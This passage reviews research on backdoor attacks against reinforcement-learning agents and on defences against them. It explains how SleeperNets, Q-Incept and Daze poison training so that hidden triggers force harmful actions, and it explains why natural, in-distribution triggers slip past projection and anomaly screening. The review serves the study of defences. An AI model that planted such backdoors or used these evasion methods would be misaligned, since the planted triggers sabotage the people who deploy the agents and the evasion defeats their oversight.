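DGBA, the robot attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, also selects which training steps to poison. It poisons the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative. The advantage is the difference between the return that followed an action and the return the agent expected, and many learning algorithms already calculate it.

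Unlike attack value, this measure doesn't depend on the target action. A large advantage means a step will strongly affect what the agent learns, but the target action may not do serious harm there. DGBA therefore chooses steps that help to plant the backdoor, while BadRL chooses steps where using it would be harmful.

The study tests its method of choosing training steps against random selection, a comparison that BadRL's experiments lacked. With random selection and everything else unchanged, attack success on the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, fell from 83.5% to 51.6%. The robot's success at its ordinary navigation task barely changed. This is good evidence that the choice of training steps can matter, although the published figures have no margins of error.

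The trigger's design mattered even more. The robot has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances. The attacker cannot control the lidar readings, so the same printed patch can accompany many different ones. DGBA trains the agent on a family of patches produced by an image generator to make its response less dependent on one exact input. Attack success fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7% when the researchers stopped varying the patch's size, brightness and other features during training.

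BadRL reached 57.0% on the same robot, ahead of TrojDRL and of SleeperNets, which reached 21.3%. With a second training algorithm, DGBA reached 76.3% and BadRL 46.5%. DGBA has an advantage in these comparisons because it updates the agent's network directly towards the target behaviour, whereas the older attacks rely on altered rewards to teach that behaviour. This direct update goes beyond the powers of the attacker the paper describes, who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data.

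DGBA is also much less sparse than BadRL. Its poisoning rate of 5% is more than 1,600 times BadRL's 0.003%. In deployment, the attacker cannot time the trigger to a single step, because the patch lies on the floor and can stay in the robot's view for longer than that.

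## Attack success against clean performance

Sparse poisoning makes an attack harder to notice and can also help preserve the agent's clean performance. Attack success and clean performance conflict partly because both depend on the same network weights, so training the agent to take the target action can also change how it responds to ordinary observations. Cui and colleagues argue that heavy poisoning disturbs the policy so much that the agent does worse at its task even when no trigger appears.

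Altered rewards can also distort the main task. An agent values a state by the rewards it expects afterwards, so a bonus on a triggered step also raises the value it assigns to the states leading to that step.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun et al., NeurIPS 2024) reports a sharp version of this conflict for weak TrojDRL in Car Racing, a simulated driving game. With a small bonus, the agents kept 96% of a clean agent's return but took the target action only 18% of the time when the trigger appeared. With a larger bonus, attack success rose to 73%, but the agents kept only 27% of the return. These are averages over three training runs, and the runs with the larger bonus varied widely.

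### Two tasks that defeat fixed rewards

On every triggered step, TrojDRL and BadRL give the agent a fixed bonus c for the target action and a penalty of c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues use two tiny tasks to prove that this method cannot work everywhere.

In the survival task, the target action ends the episode, while the other action lets the agent carry on indefinitely. Suppose the agent sees the trigger at the start. If it obeys, it earns c and the episode is over. If it refuses, it pays c but then earns c at every later step:

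obey: c

refuse: −c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 8c, so the agent learns to refuse. Refusing is better whenever γ is above 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because they don't discount the first of the later rewards. With either threshold, any fixed bonus the attacker chooses will fail on some task of this kind.

The other task has a fast and a slow route to a finish that is worth c. The fast route passes through one state on the way and the slow route through two. A clean agent takes the fast route because discounting shrinks a reward that comes later. During poisoned training, the trigger appears in each of these states with probability β, the poisoning rate. An agent that obeys it therefore earns an average bonus of βc per state:

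fast: γβc + γ²c

slow: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The slow route is better when β is greater than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that happens at any poisoning rate above 1%. The backdoor works, but the agent takes the slow route even when no trigger is present, which a tester could notice.

An attacker can raise the bonus to get the agent to comply in a difficult task, but a larger bonus also makes detours more attractive. If the bonus were ten times the reward for finishing, the slow route would yield more reward at any poisoning rate above 0.1%.

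These proofs show that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. In Breakout and Q\*bert, weak TrojDRL had an attack success rate of at least 98%, and its agents kept at least 97% of a clean agent's return.

### How SleeperNets adjusts the rewards

SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward at a triggered step with one that subtracts the agent's expected future rewards. The step's total value is then 1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what happens next.

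Suppose the grid agent is three moves from the goal, with lava to its right, and the target action is "right". If it steps into the lava, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it steps towards the goal, it can still expect 0.81 from reaching it, so the attacker sets the reward for that step to −0.81 to cancel this out. In the poisoned training data, the lava is therefore worth 1 and the safe move 0, compared with 0 and 0.81 in the real task.

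The attacker also corrects the reward for the previous step. An obedient agent now values the triggered square at 1 and the same square without the trigger at 0.81, so without the correction it would learn to seek out the trigger. Lowering the previous reward by 0.9 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.17, removes this incentive. In the task with two routes, the same correction removes the agent's reason to take the slow route.

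To make these adjustments, the attacker needs to know how much reward the agent will receive later. SleeperNets edits each episode after it ends, so the attacker can estimate this from the rewards that followed.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in the altered task's triggered states, a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes the target action. They also prove that, in ordinary states, a policy is optimal in the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original one. An agent that learned the altered task perfectly would therefore achieve both of the attacker's aims at any poisoning rate below 100%.

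In theory, then, attack success and clean performance do not conflict. But the theorems describe the best possible policy and do not show that a neural network will find it in a reasonable time. They also rely on exact future values, which a real attacker can only estimate.

### What SleeperNets achieved

SleeperNets reached 100% attack success in all six tasks where Rathbun and colleagues compared it with weak TrojDRL and BadRL-M. The table shows how much of a clean agent's return each attack preserved, capped at 100%.

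| Task | SleeperNets | Weak TrojDRL | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High clean performance means little if the attack fails. Agents poisoned with BadRL-M kept all of their return in Highway Merge but almost never responded to the trigger.

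The differences in attack success are more convincing than some of the differences in clean return. In Safety Car, SleeperNets' clean return had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across runs, which is larger than its lead over the other attacks. The researchers also reported the best result for each attack and tried more settings for SleeperNets than for the others.

The trade-off is clearer in Highway Merge because the researchers varied the poisoning rate. SleeperNets exceeded 95% attack success at a rate of 0.25%. Weak TrojDRL needed ten times that rate, 2.5%, to exceed 90%, and its agents then lost 11% of their return.

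The adjustment for future rewards cannot explain SleeperNets' advantage in that experiment, because the researchers switched it off to keep the reward changes on triggered steps as large as those of the other attacks. They credit the advantage to editing episodes after they end, but SleeperNets still corrected the reward before each triggered step, which may also have helped. Removing the adjustment cut attack success from 100% to 22% in Car Racing but made no difference in Breakout and Safety Car.

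### When the reward changes are too large

The main weakness of SleeperNets is that its reward changes grow with the agent's expected future reward. Suppose an agent can either take the target action, which ends the episode with no reward, or take another action and receive a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards have a discounted sum of 99. To cancel them, the attacker has to set the reward for the other action to −99, in a task whose real rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

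Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who looks for outliers could find such values. Fixed bonuses can stand out too. In the Highway Merge tests, the bonus for a single step was larger than the roughly 15 points an agent earns in a whole episode.

A developer might stop the attack by accident. Training software often clips rewards, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest limit. Clipping would turn the −99 into 0, and the agent would again prefer to refuse.

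### Keeping the rewards within their normal range

*Adversarial Inception* (Rathbun et al., ICML 2025) limits the attacker to rewards between the lowest and highest that the task naturally gives. In the example above, the attacker can then offer at most 1 for the target action, while refusing is still worth 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as strong TrojDRL does, doesn't solve the problem, because the action still ends the episode and the agent correctly learns that it is worth only 1.

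An inception attack instead replaces the recorded action with the target action at a step where the agent chose well. In the example, the target action then appears to lead to the 99 points of later reward. The bonus of 1 brings its apparent value to 100, so the agent learns to prefer it.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in this altered task also achieves both of the attacker's aims, without any reward outside the normal range. They built a practical version, Q-Incept, which estimates how good each of the agent's actions was. The table compares its attack success with that of SleeperNets and TrojDRL when all three must keep their rewards within the range seen so far.

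| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

At these rates, Q-Incept's agents also had the best clean scores of the three in five of the seven tasks. They had the lowest scores in the other two, Pacman and Highway Merge, although the gap in Pacman was small compared with the variation between runs.

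Falsifying the recorded actions accounts for most of the attack's success. In CAGE-2, where the agent defends a simulated computer network and the target action is to do nothing, attack success fell below 5% when the researchers left the recorded actions unchanged.

More poisoning did not always help the older attacks. When the poisoning rate in Frogger rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, SleeperNets' attack success dropped from 46% to zero. Possibly the permitted rewards were too small to make the target action worthwhile, and the extra examples only taught the agent this more clearly.

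Highway Merge remained difficult to attack even with one step in ten poisoned. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for refusing the target action.

Rathbun and colleagues describe Q-Incept's rewards as indistinguishable from natural ones, based on a comparison of reward values in one game, Q\*bert. Q-Incept gives each triggered step the highest or lowest reward seen so far, so a developer might still notice that extreme rewards had become more common. They don't test whether checking for this would reveal the attack.

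### Leaving the rewards alone

The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* punishes an agent for not taking the target action when triggered by making it act at random for a while. The attack doesn't alter rewards, so a developer can't find it by inspecting them. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under this attack always takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal in the original task. Their proof assumes that acting at random is never part of the best strategy, which is true of most tasks people would train an agent for.

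Daze was tested on simulated robot tasks, two of which were later transferred to real robots. In Intersection, a robot has to cross a junction without hitting another robot. In Waiter, it carries a ball on a plate to a table. The table compares Daze with SleeperNets-C, an adaptation of SleeperNets for agents that choose from a continuous range of movements. An attack succeeds if the agent's action is close enough to the target action.

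| Task | Attack success, Daze | Attack success, SleeperNets-C | Clean return, Daze | Clean return, SleeperNets-C | Return of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0% | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 227 | 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 393 | 404 | 441 |

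In Intersection, SleeperNets-C had the higher attack success rate, but its agents lost a third of their clean return. Their return varied so much between training runs that some agents probably failed at the ordinary task while others did it well. Daze's agents lost 5% of their return in Intersection and 11% in Waiter.

SleeperNets-C's failures in the first three tasks are weak evidence against reward poisoning in general, because the original attack was not designed for continuous movements. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a better adaptation might be more effective.

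In four Atari games, Daze had an attack success rate of 97.6% to 99.9%. The Daze paper also reports that its agents kept much higher clean scores than agents poisoned by earlier methods, but the comparison with Q-Incept is misleading. The paper lists a poisoning rate of 0.3% for every attack, yet its clean scores for Q-Incept are identical to those that *Adversarial Inception* reports at 0.05% to 0.1%. In Pacman, the Daze paper gives Q-Incept a clean score of 457, while *Adversarial Inception* reports 583 at a rate of 0.3%, which is close to Daze's 592.

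Daze also alters more training steps than its poisoning rate suggests, because that rate excludes steps with random actions. In Half Cheetah, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps, and random actions took up another 2%.

Too much poisoning can reduce both attack success and clean performance. With the longest punishments tested in Hopper, raising the share of triggered steps from 0.25% to 2% reduced attack success from 95% to 86% and clean return from 2,461 to 1,408.

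For the physical robots, the paper provides videos and speeds from a few runs, but no success rate. This evidence shows that the backdoor can transfer to hardware, but not how reliably.

### The guarantees assume an unnatural trigger

The theorems behind Adversarial Inception and Daze share SleeperNets' assumption that triggered and ordinary states never overlap. BadRL's theorem makes a similar assumption about the states the attacker targets. The paper justifies this with the example of a white patch, which the original environment would not normally produce.

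BadRL's theorem states that a policy exists that takes the target action whenever the trigger appears in a targeted state and otherwise performs as well as the best clean policy. The assumption is useful here because a policy can assign any action to any observation. If clean and triggered observations do not overlap, the policy can copy the best clean policy on the clean ones and take the target action on the triggered ones. The theorem does not show that an agent will learn this policy from a few poisoned steps. It also assumes that each targeted state has only one best action, but only to rule out ties.

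The researchers also designed their experiments to satisfy the assumption. In Safety Car, the trigger in *SleeperNets* made the robot's distance sensor report four vases around it, although the task contains only one. In the Bitcoin task, the trigger was an extra yes-or-no input. Rathbun and colleagues avoided changing the prices because a changed price might make the target action a sensible response to false information. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* also used an artificial extra input as the trigger for Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher. The high success rates of these attacks are therefore weak evidence about how well natural triggers would work.

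With an in-distribution trigger, the two sets overlap. When the lava cross appears by chance in an ordinary episode, a good clean policy avoids it, while a successfully backdoored policy steps into it. The network receives the same observation whether the cross appears by chance or the attacker causes it, so it cannot do both. Perfect attack success and perfect clean performance are therefore incompatible unless the target action is also the best one. The loss of clean performance depends on how often the trigger appears and how much reward the agent loses each time it responds.

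A natural trigger also limits how sparse the poisoning can be, because the agent learns to ignore the trigger whenever it appears by chance in clean training. In Colorful Memory, a given pattern on three wall squares appears in about one in 216 ordinary episodes. If an attacker poisoned only 0.025% of episodes, the rate TrojDRL used for training steps, clean appearances would outnumber poisoned ones by about 18 to 1, and the agent would learn to behave normally when it saw the pattern. Ashcraft and colleagues avoided this problem by poisoning a fifth of the parallel training environments.

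### How often the trigger appears by accident

Ashcraft and colleagues give the number of possible colour patterns for each trigger in Colorful Memory. The chances in the table were calculated for this report from those counts, assuming that each wall square independently takes one of the six colours with equal probability.

| Trigger | Possible patterns | Chance in one episode | Chance within 1,000 episodes | Chance within 10,000 episodes | Chance within 1 million episodes |
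|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares | 216 | 0.46% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Nine squares | 10,077,696 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| All twelve squares | 2,176,782,336 | Less than one in 2 billion | 0.00005% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

For the three-square trigger, the chance of at least one appearance in 1,000 episodes is

1 − (215/216)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Even if the agent chose the wrong object every time it saw the pattern, its success rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. Yet a buyer who ran 1,000 tests would almost certainly see the backdoor activate, on average between four and five times.

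Someone who sees an agent fail may not recognise a backdoor. Four or five wrong choices would stand out if the agent otherwise never failed, but they would be easier to dismiss in a task like Modified Safety Gymnasium, where even clean agents fail about 1% of the time.

The nine-square trigger is far safer for the attacker during testing, because ten thousand test episodes would have a one in a thousand chance of including it. But a widely used agent could run many more episodes than its buyer tested, and the chance rises to 9.4% over a million episodes. These figures cover only exact matches, so an agent that also reacts to similar patterns would misfire more often.

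### How often training succeeds

Natural triggers could also lower attack success if they are harder for agents to learn. Ashcraft and colleagues counted how many of their training runs reached a 95% success rate, across a wider range of triggers and settings than in their main results.

| Environment | Kind of trigger | Clean agents, ordinary task | Poisoned agents, ordinary task | Poisoned agents, triggered task |
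|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Out-of-distribution | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | In-distribution | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | In-distribution | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | In-distribution | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The last two columns are separate counts, so they do not show what share of agents succeeded at both tasks, as a useful backdoor requires. In Randomized LavaWorld, that share is at most 13.4%.

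Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder to learn, but their counts don't show that they consistently are. These triggers produced both the highest and the lowest success rates on the triggered task, with LavaWorld's artificial trigger in between.

The strongest evidence that the two aims conflict comes from Randomized LavaWorld. Every clean agent learned the ordinary task, but 16% of the poisoned agents did not. The natural trigger may not be the only reason, because the planted behaviour was also stricter than in plain LavaWorld.

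In Colorful Memory, the ordinary task was difficult to learn, and only 50% of the clean agents learned it. The poisoned agents did better, which Ashcraft and colleagues suggest may be because learning the backdoor required additional training. The 67.2% and 50% figures come from agents with different training, so we can't infer from them that the backdoor was easier to learn than the ordinary task.

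Training in Modified Safety Gymnasium used a different algorithm, and the trigger there produced nearly constant sensor readings. Either might explain the high success rate. None of the four environments had both a natural and an artificial trigger, so in these counts the trigger's origin is confounded with the task, the network and the planted behaviour.

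## Why screening observations misses these triggers

A backdoor does nothing until the agent observes the trigger, so one defence is to check each observation before the agent acts on it. Because the agent's owner usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, a screening program has to learn what normal observations look like and treat anything else as suspect. This can work against TrojDRL's patch, because no such patch appears in normal Breakout frames.

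An in-distribution trigger is a normal observation, so screening for abnormal observations misses it. In Colorful Memory, for example, the nine-square trigger is exactly as likely as any other colouring of those squares. Even a screening program with perfect knowledge of the environment would have no basis for singling it out. If the program rejected the trigger for being rare, it would have to reject every other colouring too.

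Such a trigger can still leave other traces. For instance, it would be suspicious if the same rare wall pattern appeared twice in a day. The network also has to react to the trigger, so a detector can examine the agent's internal activity or its actions instead of its input.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a screening defence for people who download a policy and cannot afford to retrain it. The owner must be able to run the policy for a while without triggers, for example by test-driving a self-driving car in an enclosed facility. The defence doesn't decide whether an observation contains a trigger. It removes from every observation the kinds of variation that were missing from the clean ones:

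1. The owner runs the policy without triggers and collects n observations, ideally from separate episodes.
2. Each observation is a list of D numbers, or a point in D-dimensional space. A standard calculation finds the directions u₁, u₂, … in which these points vary, and the variance λ₁, λ₂, … along each, from largest to smallest.
3. The owner keeps the d directions with the most variance. Together they form the "safe subspace".
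4. In use, a program projects each new observation s onto this subspace and passes only the projection to the policy:

P(s) = (u₁·s)u₁ + (u₂·s)u₂ + … + (u_d·s)u_d

Bharti and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that observes a point on a plane. In normal use the second coordinate is always 0, so the safe subspace is a horizontal line. At (3, 0), moving left gives no reward at first but is worth 99 in the long run if γ = 0.99, while moving right gives a reward of 1 and then nothing. The attacker shifts the observation up to (3, 2), where the backdoored policy moves right.

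The projection removes the vertical part of the observation. It turns (3, 2) back into (3, 0), and the agent moves left. The size of the vertical shift makes no difference, since (3, 0.1) and (3, 200) also become (3, 0). But if the attacker shifts the observation along the line to (5, 0), the projection leaves it unchanged. A diagonal shift to (5, 2) becomes (5, 0), so the horizontal part of the trigger gets through.

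The safe subspace is also larger than the set of observations the environment can produce. If the agent never goes beyond 10 on the line, the point (50, 0) is out-of-distribution, but the projection still leaves it unchanged. The defence can therefore miss artificial triggers as well as natural ones. Natural triggers are especially likely to pass because ordinary observations define the subspace. In Colorful Memory, each wall square changes colour between episodes, so every colouring lies inside the subspace if the owner keeps the directions in which the colours vary.

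### What the guarantee covers

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an attacker can cost the protected agent, compared with the best possible policy:

lost return ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

L is the maximum rate at which the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. The sum under the square root is the ordinary variation that the projection discards, and discarding it can reduce the agent's return even without an attack. The last term, ε, comes from estimating the subspace from a limited sample, and halving it takes about four times as many clean observations. The limit holds with high probability, even if the attacker changes the trigger from step to step.

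The limit can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. Even without the last term, the limit is useful only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

The proof also assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, so that P(s + trigger) = P(s) and the policy receives the same input as it would without the attack. Bharti and colleagues list this assumption among the defence's limitations.

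The triggers in their own experiments fit the assumption. One agent played Boxing from 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that is otherwise always zero. The other played Breakout from images, and the trigger was a small square near the top left of the screen. Both agents regained their normal scores even with the trigger present. This took at most 24 clean observations in Boxing and about 33,000 in Breakout.

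Bharti and colleagues also had to choose how many directions to keep. Keeping too few removed information the agent needed to play, while keeping too many could let the trigger through. In Breakout, where each observation contains 28,224 numbers, they kept about 20,000 directions.

### A white square and a missing tile

Vyas and colleagues tested the projection in Breakout against a white square and their missing tile. It is unclear whether the missing tile counts as an in-distribution trigger. The projection raised the agent's score above its normal level when the trigger was the white square, but it did not improve the score when the trigger was the missing tile, no matter how many clean observations they used.

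They also varied the number of directions, up to 28,000, and saw only a minor improvement above 25,000. Keeping nearly all the directions leaves the screen almost unchanged, so this improvement probably doesn't mean the defence had begun to work. Low scores with few directions are also hard to interpret, since discarding too much of the screen harms the agent's play anyway. The clearest evidence is a pair of projected screens in which the white square has disappeared but the gap in the tiles remains.

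The ball knocks out tiles in ordinary play, so the pixels in that part of the screen vary and the subspace includes gaps. The pixels under the white square hardly vary. A trigger therefore survives the projection if ordinary play changes the same pixels in similar ways, whether or not the game could produce the whole screen. An artificial patch drawn over the tiles might have survived too. The experiment covers only one such trigger in one game.

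Vyas and colleagues found that the defence took several days to run, longer than training the agent, and concluded that it was impractical. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues later measured a total of about 2.2 hours. Finding the subspace took 56 minutes, and playing 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes, up from 14 without the defence. This more than fivefold slowdown in play could still rule the defence out for agents that have to react quickly.

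Yu and colleagues also measured how the projection affected agents with TrojDRL's backdoors:

| Game | Normal score | Score with trigger | Projected, no trigger | Projected, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 212 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 282 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 902 | 825 |

In Breakout and Seaquest, the protected agents scored about the same with and without the trigger, so the projection seems to have neutralised the patch. But it also cut the agents' scores to roughly half their normal level. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the projection distorting every observation. A small clean sample may have made the distortion worse. Yu and colleagues estimated the subspace from only ten episodes in their timing test, while Bharti and colleagues recommend independent observations and needed tens of thousands in Breakout.

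### When a trigger lies partly inside the subspace

*ORAN-DEFEND* (July 2026) applies the projection to agents that manage mobile phone networks. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The trigger makes the connection look worse than it is. For the main test, the researchers removed the part of the trigger that lay inside the safe subspace, so Bharti and colleagues' assumption held by design.

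Under that condition, the defence worked against all four attacks in the study: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The agents recovered all the return they had lost to the attacks. The distance between an observation and its projection also worked as a trigger detector. Given one triggered and one clean observation, it ranked the triggered one as more suspicious 98% to 100% of the time.

These results show that the projection can remove such a trigger, but they barely test whether it preserves useful information. The agent has only two actions, one normal and one harmful, so it can do well by always choosing the normal one. Recovery stayed at 100% even with eight clean samples, which can reveal at most eight of the 160 directions. An Atari agent needs far more of the information in its observation, which may be why the projection did much more damage in Yu and colleagues' tests.

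The researchers then used the whole trigger, including the part inside the subspace. To measure how much of it lay outside, they divided the length of the outside part by the length of the whole trigger. For the diagonal shift from (3, 0) to (5, 2), this is 2/√8, or about 71%.

| Attack | Share of trigger outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
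| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The projection failed almost completely once a large part of the trigger lay inside the subspace. For the last three attacks, the alarm also did little better than chance. Some triggered observations lay closer to the subspace than clean ones.

An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal observations, recovered most of the return that the projection could not. The agent acts on the reconstructed observations. Unlike the projection, an autoencoder can learn complicated relationships between measurements. The trigger probably made the measurements disagree in ways they rarely do in a real network, and the autoencoder could correct the disagreement. A trigger that the environment produces by itself creates no such disagreement,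 although an autoencoder might still blur a pattern it had never seen in training.

A small classifier perfectly separated triggered from clean observations for all four attacks. It is less useful in practice because it learned from labelled examples of both, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't supply triggered examples.

*ORAN-DEFEND* also tested supposedly clean samples that contained triggers. When 10% of the sample was contaminated, recovery from the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero because the subspace now included the trigger. A natural trigger can enter the sample without the attacker's help, though a rare one would make up much less than 10% of it.

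### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can also search the network for a trigger before deploying the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed such a method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label, such as "cat", a program searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to every image. For a normal label, that change usually covers a large part of each image. If an attacker has planted a small patch that always produces "cat", the search should find a change no larger than that patch. The program flags any label that needs a much smaller change than the others.

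Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small and works on almost any image, that most labels have no backdoor, and that the defender has some correctly labelled images. TrojDRL's patch has the right form for this search, but the lava cross does not. The cross appears in different parts of the agent's view, and the agent may need any of several moves to reach it, so no single change to the observation corresponds to a single planted action.

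Unusual actions are hard to spot when an agent has few to choose from, as with Bharti and colleagues' Breakout agent, which had only three. A small change to the observation can also be a good reason to act differently. If someone drew a ball to the right of the paddle, a clean agent might well move right.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes further problems in two-player games. The trigger can be a sequence of moves of unknown length, and a robot's actions can vary continuously, so the defender has no short list of outputs to test. The harm also takes time to appear, and in the paper's games a triggered agent's falling reward became a reliable sign only after about 40 steps. PolicyCleanse therefore trains an opponent to find moves that reduce the agent's reward. After making these moves, the opponent stands still for 50 steps while the program records how the agent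 does.

Yu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse did poorly even against TrojDRL's conspicuous patch. In Breakout, the triggered agent scored 33 without the defence and 23 with it. In Space Invaders, the defence raised the score from 114 to 397, still well below the normal 722. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger. Natural triggers can't explain them, because the patch was artificial.

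Two methods designed for agents, BIRD and SHINE, did better. They reconstruct the trigger using the agent's rewards and then retrain the policy. BIRD raised the Breakout score with the trigger present to 404, and SHINE raised it to 571. Both were less effective when the trigger was a patch that had to appear in the four corners of the screen in turn. BIRD recovered 74% of the lost performance in that test, compared with 88% against ordinary attacks, and SHINE recovered 88%, compared with 107%. The averages cover different sets of tasks, so the exact differences mean little.

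### Triggers tuned to the network

Cui and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and the projection against BadRL. Neural Cleanse failed to find the trigger, and the projection did not stop the trigger from working. The main paper gives no scores for either test, so readers can't tell whether the projection weakened the attack.

Cui and colleagues believe that Neural Cleanse failed because BadRL tunes its trigger to fit the agent's main task, so the backdoored policy behaves much like a clean one. They say the projection failed because tuning keeps the change to the observation small. This second explanation is less convincing, because the projection removes a change according to its direction, whatever its size, and BadRL's tuning formula contains no term that favours a small trigger. Tuning may instead have selected pixels that the agent already relied on, which are likely to vary in normal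 play and so belong to the safe subspace.

*ORAN-DEFEND*'s full recovery from BadRL doesn't contradict this result, because that study used BadRL's rule for choosing which steps to poison but not its tuned trigger.

Li and colleagues reported that defenses failed similarly against TooBadRL, whose trigger changes a single observed number. Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers in four control tasks. The projection lowered the attack's combined score for attack success and clean performance by less than 6%. These agents observe at most a few dozen numbers, nearly all of which vary in normal use, so the projection can discard little without also harming the agent.

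Neither result is evidence that natural triggers are hard to detect, because both attacks used triggers tuned to the network rather than natural ones.

### Testing whether natural triggers are harder to detect

Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised in 2021 that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect because detectors typically look for anomalies, but they did not test a detector. The Breakout tile experiment is the closest to a direct comparison, but it tested only one defence and the game may not be able to produce the tile trigger. A better experiment would plant a natural and an artificial trigger in the same environment, train the agents to respond in the same way, and run the same detectors on both.

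An input filter that accepts every observation the environment can produce must also accept an in-distribution trigger, because the trigger is one of those observations. A stricter filter could reject rare observations, but it would also reject harmless ones. The number of false alarms would depend on the environment, and the Breakout study did not measure it.

Detectors that examine the agent instead of its observations don't have this limitation. Vyas and colleagues found that the lava cross, a natural trigger, produced unusual activity inside a backdoored agent's network, even though the lava itself was normal.

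## Detection from activations, behaviour and weights

Given the same observation, a backdoored agent walks into a lava cross that a clean agent would walk around. The two networks must therefore differ in their weights, activations and actions, and a defender can look for signs of the backdoor in any of these.

The signs can be faint. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which examine activity inside the network, missed them in the Stop-and-Go and BLAST experiments.

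### Counting unusual neurons

Vyas and colleagues tested whether a natural trigger shows up in a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an observation. They trained one clean and one backdoored agent in Ashcraft and Karra's Parameterized LavaWorld, with a cross of lava as the trigger. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 ordinary episodes. Many neurons behaved differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was, and the differences were statistically significant.

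They then built a detector that learns only from clean episodes:

1. The owner runs the agent through 10,000 episodes without the trigger and records the activations.
2. For each neuron, the owner sets a normal range, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its recorded values.
3. In use, a program counts how many activations fall outside their normal ranges.
4. If the count exceeds a cutoff, the program flags the episode.

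A range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile leaves out 4% of a neuron's normal values, so in a group of 100 neurons, about four will typically be outside their ranges at any moment, even without a trigger. The detector therefore raises an alarm only when the number outside exceeds a cutoff.

The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94 out of 1. This version was the best of 720 combinations of nine ranges and 80 cutoffs, and picking it requires triggered episodes that a real owner wouldn't have. But the selection may not have mattered much, because most of the nine ranges had an AUC above 0.95, meaning that a random triggered episode would score as more suspicious than a random clean one over 95% of the time. An owner could also choose a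 cutoff from clean episodes alone by deciding how many false alarms to accept.

The F1 score of 0.94 understates how much of a problem false alarms would be in use, because it applies to a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean episodes. If only one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the same detector would raise more than 30 false alarms for every true alarm.

The test also scored whole episodes, so it doesn't show whether the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava. Vyas and colleagues don't report how often the detector would flag the cross in the clean agent. An unfamiliar arrangement of lava might cause unusual activity in any network. If so, the detector partly measures rarity and could also flag harmless patterns missing from the clean episodes.

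### Earlier defences that start from lost reward

PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE search for a trigger that makes the agent lose reward, then retrain the agent, which requires access to its weights. PolicyCleanse assumes that the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves, while BIRD and SHINE can also handle triggers that change the observation.

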